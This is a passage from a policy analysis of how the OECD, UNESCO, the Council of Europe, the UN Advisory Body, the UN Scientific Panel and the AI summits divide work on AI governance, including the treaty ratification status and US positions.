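These tools partly duplicate each other, because the OECD and UNESCO both collect information on national strategies, laws and institutions. Chile and Mexico, for example, are OECD members and have also gone through UNESCO's assessment, so their officials have probably had to describe many of the same policies twice. UNESCO could have relied more on existing work. Its Recommendation allows for "contributions to existing initiatives", but its promise to avoid duplicating work covers only other UN bodies, and the OECD is not one.

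The OECD's database and UNESCO's readiness assessments differ more in purpose than in data. The database catalogues policies so that officials can see how other countries have handled a problem. A readiness assessment examines one country in depth, including its laws, infrastructure, education and research, to find out whether it can carry out an AI policy at all. Thailand has not adhered to the OECD AI Principles, so its assessment does not duplicate an OECD review of adherents.

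A shared questionnaire for the basic facts would save governments work, and each organisation could still do its own analysis. The joint G7 toolkit suggests that the two secretariats could manage this if their members asked.

### Ratification and the United States

The treaty was still not in force on 23 October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU had ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications were needed, at least three of them from member states. Even if these had come within days, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

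Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 members have signed its AI convention. This understates European support, because the EU signed for its own area of responsibility and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Of the 19 members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. Support is weaker among the 11 non-member states that took part in the talks. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, but Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

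<br>

Switzerland may be among the next to ratify. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) announced a conference in Zurich that September to discuss, among other things, Switzerland's path to ratification. The Conference of the Parties cannot be formed, or receive reports to review, until enough states ratify.

The United States, under President Biden, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, so the treaty would not bind the country even once in force.

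The United States has an even weaker link to the UNESCO Recommendation. It attended the negotiations as a non-member observer, alongside delegates from 102 member states, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). It rejoined UNESCO in 2023, but Axios reported in *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) that it will leave again on 31 December 2026 and remain a full member until then. It previously left at the end of 1984 and at the end of 2018.

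American companies will still have to follow any laws that other countries base on the Recommendation. But the United States will lose its vote on UNESCO's future AI work, and experts cited by Axios expect China to gain influence across the UN system. From January 2027, the OECD AI Principles will be the only one of the three texts that the United States has formally joined and still supports as a member of the organisation that issued it.

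## Who does which task: the OECD, the UN and the AI summits

International organisations also review national AI policies, track AI accidents and advise governments on the science. In December 2023 the UN Advisory Body listed the practical tasks of this kind that it thought the world needed. The OECD replied three months later that it already did many of them.

### The UN's list and the OECD's reply

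The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* proposes seven governance functions, which the press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presents as the report's central proposal. The report divides these functions into fifteen narrower tasks and estimates how long each would take to set up. Research tasks could start within a year, while enforcement, emergency response and verification would need three years or more. The Advisory Body did not specify who should do the work, and wrote that the UN should not try to be "the sole arbiter of AI governance".

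The OECD commented on all fifteen tasks and suggested joint action on nine. The table shows four where it had something to offer.

| Task | What the UN Advisory Body wanted | What the OECD ran in March 2024 | What the OECD offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reviews | A public review of AI policies at least every six months | A database covering 70 jurisdictions, a survey of governments every six months and a yearly review | To add the missing UN members, possibly under joint UN, OECD and European Commission branding |
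| Horizon scanning | A report on risks that cross borders | An expert group on AI futures, set up in 2023 | A place in the group for the UN Secretariat |
| Risk classification | A rating of AI models on a four-step scale | A 2022 framework for describing AI systems | Joint workshops |
| Incident monitoring | Information-sharing between states, as part of enforcement | A public monitor of AI incidents | A joint second version of the monitor |

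The OECD's claim was strongest on policy reviews, because in a separate survey the UN would have asked many of the same officials the same questions. But the OECD's database was far from global, and still is. By April 2026 it held more than 2,200 initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD, while the UN has 193 members.

The OECD had a group with a mandate for horizon scanning, chaired by Francesca Rossi of IBM and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, but it had produced little yet. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024), an attendee's account of the group's meeting that November, describes the members as still defining their future areas of research. The OECD also defended other work outside the UN, telling the UN Advisory Body that the AI summits and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of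 them, were "credible options" for some of the tasks.

The incident monitor draws its cases from news media worldwide, so it is quick and independent of governments but misses incidents that journalists do not learn about. The UN Advisory Body later proposed that governments voluntarily tell each other about serious incidents that had stretched or exceeded their capacity to respond. Such reports would complement the monitor, because a ministry may know about a failure that never reached the press.

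The OECD's framework describes an AI system along five dimensions: the people it affects, its economic context, its data, its model and its task. A policymaker can use the framework to see why face recognition is convenient for unlocking a phone and dangerous in other settings. But it does not show whether a particular new model is too risky to release, so the OECD had not already done the risk classification that the UN Advisory Body had in mind.

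The OECD had even less to offer on the hardest tasks. For emergency response, it cited only exploratory work by the futures group. For enforcement, it also cited its national contact points, offices in 50 countries that help settle complaints about multinational companies out of court. Participants in the consultations on the interim report also told the UN Advisory Body that nobody had yet made the case for giving an international institution such powers over AI.

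The OECD proposed a general division of labour. It credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity building (helping governments and companies gain the skills and resources to use and regulate AI), AI for social benefit and human rights law. The OECD described its own main role as expert analysis and the exchange of good practice, including work with business.

This split is sensible but hard to keep to, because advice on policy easily turns into training. The OECD departed from it in the same document, where it listed a toolkit for public officials, its reviews of individual countries and its work with the African Union under capacity building, and proposed to advise governments jointly with the UN. It has since gone further and is developing an AI policy toolkit with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

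### The count of states outside the other initiatives

The UN Advisory Body's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), bases much of its case for a UN role on a count of which states belonged to initiatives elsewhere. The sample was seven initiatives from outside the UN that cover more than one region:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019);
- the G20 AI Principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2022–2024);
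- a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024).

| Number of the seven initiatives a state was party to | States |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |
| Total | 193 |

The seven states at the top are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 at the bottom are 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. None of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states is among them.

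No state outside the G7 could have scored seven, because the sample included the G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries were party to it. The two states that scored six were missing only that statement, so without it nine states would have been party to everything. The number of states party to none would still be 118.

The sample also includes some commitments more than once, because the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's and GPAI is based on the OECD principles too. A country in all three groups scores three points for largely the same ideas, which makes the leading states look more deeply involved than they are.

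Leaving out UN texts affects the count of 118 most. The UN Advisory Body stated in a footnote that it had excluded the UNESCO Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Nearly every country was a member of UNESCO, so including its Recommendation would have cut the count to almost zero. The General Assembly adopted the first of the two resolutions unanimously, so including that would have cut the count to zero. The count also excludes regional work, such as the African Union's, and does not treat a state as involved merely because the African Union or the EU took part.

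"Party" is also a loose term here. For the Framework Convention, it means that a state took part in the drafting, even if it never signed. The UN Advisory Body acknowledged that the seven initiatives were not always comparable. The 118 states also have a much smaller share of the world's population than of its governments, because China, India and Indonesia all accepted the G20 AI Principles.

The figure of 118 is still a fair count of the states outside these seven groups. Those states had some say on AI, since they had helped to adopt UNESCO's text, but they lacked a regular meeting on AI governance that every state could attend, and the UN had none in 2024. This is a good argument for a UN forum but a weaker one for having the UN repeat the OECD's research, because a government can use a database without belonging to the organisation that runs it.

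Several of the seven initiatives are open to new members, but the UN Advisory Body doubted that excluded states would join fast enough. The number of adherents to the OECD AI Principles has grown slowly, which supports that doubt.

### From recommendations to a UN panel and dialogue

The UN Advisory Body's final report makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network for capacity building, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It gives the OECD a supporting role. The scientific panel would build on research by the OECD and GPAI, and the AI office would keep a collection of laws and policies in cooperation with "existing efforts, such as OECD". The report drops the six-monthly policy review that was on the interim list. The OECD's reply may well have contributed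 to this, though the UN Advisory Body also received more than 250 other written submissions.

The proposed fund would have helped poorer countries pay for skills, computing power and data, which the OECD did not offer to do. The UN Advisory Body estimated that these countries needed between $350 million and $1 billion a year for this. An existing UN fund for development goals had financed only one project under its digital policy stream, worth $250,000.

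On 22 September 2024 the OECD and the UN announced closer cooperation. They would concentrate on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations' *UN and OECD announce next steps in collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The announcement included no timetable, budget or joint body. The General Assembly later created a separate body, the UN Scientific Panel, for much the same purpose. The OECD's policy database entry *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) dates the founding resolution to 26 August 2025.

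The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), cites at least eight OECD publications and tools among its nearly 400 references. They include the incident monitor, a new index for comparing countries, and studies of competition, disinformation and schools. The panel describes AI systems as inferring from inputs how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, actions or decisions", with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. This is the OECD definition almost word for word, with "actions" added and no source given. The addition suits AI agents, which the panel treats as a major change for governance.

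The panel was less impressed by the OECD as a place for governments to talk. It listed the OECD's partnership with GPAI among several venues, including the AI summits, that it called "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It also misnamed GPAI a "general purpose AI partnership". It suggested that a UN platform, alongside the other venues, was a promising way to hold a continuous dialogue open to every state. The OECD nevertheless includes GPAI in its own list of OECD contributions that the panel "recognises", though the panel's mention of it was not much of an endorsement.

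In April 2026, before the first Global Dialogue, the OECD warned against duplication and wrote that the Dialogue's value lay in "broadening existing policy deliberations to a wider global audience". It said the Dialogue could spread the OECD's definitions, incident-reporting framework and data, and should involve international organisations from outside the UN. This would avoid wasted effort, but OECD members would write the material and most other countries would receive it, which is close to the arrangement that the UN Advisory Body had criticised.

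The Dialogue first met in July 2026, in a session that the United Nations had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The UN Scientific Panel released its findings on 1 July so that delegates could use them, and it promised to take account of the Dialogue's results. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The UN Advisory Body had wanted to link scientists and governments in this way, as the UN's climate panel and climate conferences do.

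### The United States' objections

The United States is the largest obstacle to any global rules on AI that the UN might propose. The UN Scientific Panel cites an estimate that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, so rules that did not apply to it would miss much of the most advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing the UN Scientific Panel's members. Two of the 40 members are nonetheless from the United States, because members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

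Washington's criticism extends beyond the UN. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks. The administration supported cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many of these efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had come under Chinese influence. The first Trump administration had backed the OECD AI Principles in 2019. The OECD is still easier for Washington to accept than the UN, because China is not a member, its AI texts are not binding and the United States can block any it dislikes. But the Action Plan gives little reason to think that the United States would support a larger role for the OECD just to keep the UN out.

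### What the AI summits added

The summit declarations have become more explicit about other organisations. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments promised to work through "existing international fora" but did not name the OECD, and mentioned the UN only in connection with its development goals. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU welcomed the newly revised OECD AI Principles and the General Assembly's first AI resolution, and looked forward to the UN Advisory Body's final report. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, lists the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe among those with existing initiatives. These passages politely acknowledge other organisations but do not settle which organisation should do what.

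The summits were a poor place to settle which body does which task because attendance changed from one to the next. The UN Advisory Body pointed out that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. The OECD and GPAI have used the summits for their own work. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, GPAI held a ministerial meeting and contributed events on transparency, open-source tools and AI in agriculture.

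The OECD's clearest practical task on AI came from the G7. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD then helped to build a framework through which these organisations publicly report how they follow the code. The UN has no equivalent, and the work suits the OECD because of its long-standing links to business.

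Only a small share of the world's AI developers took part in the first round, in 2025. The OECD gives the total as "25 reports by 9 organisations", but the nine may have been meant as a number of countries, since almost three reports per organisation would be odd for a first round. The OECD reports that the exercise helped participants coordinate their teams and reassure clients and investors. This evidence comes from companies that chose to take part, and it does not show that their systems became safer. The OECD was finalising a shorter version of the framework in April 2026.

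### Three sources of scientific advice

Governments can now get scientific advice on AI from the International AI Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel and the OECD's expert groups. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative to the report's advisory panel. The OECD therefore nominated one of the panel's 32 members, but it does not write or control the report, because the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content.

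| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | OECD expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | OECD's AI work, now joined with GPAI |
| Experts | More than 100 | 40 | More than 500 |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses | Specific topics, such as incidents, AI agents and computing power |
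| Main product | A periodic review of the evidence | A yearly report and shorter briefs | Definitions, data and policy guidance |

The Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel overlap most. Both review research on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel cites the Safety Report, including to support one of the panel's main arguments, that governments waiting for firm evidence about AI may get it too late to act. So far the two seem to cooperate more than compete. The panel covers subjects that the Safety Report does not, such as farming, culture and languages with little online text, and it answers to all UN member states. The Safety Report can go deeper into technical risks. If governments tire of receiving two reviews, the Safety Report is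 probably the more vulnerable, because the summits that gave rise to it have no permanent secretariat.

The UN Scientific Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", whereas the OECD's expert groups help write guidance that governments and companies can apply. A ministry might learn from the panel that AI agents are hard to supervise, then go to the OECD for a definition of an agent or a form for reporting an incident.

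That separation may not last, because the panel plans to move into the OECD's main field with a brief on AI governance instruments and how well they work. The panel has already counted more than 40 types of instrument and found little evidence of their effects. The OECD's database of 2,200 policies would be a natural starting point, but it only records what governments have adopted, so it cannot show which policies made AI safer or more useful. The two organisations could study the policies' effects together under their 2024 agreement.
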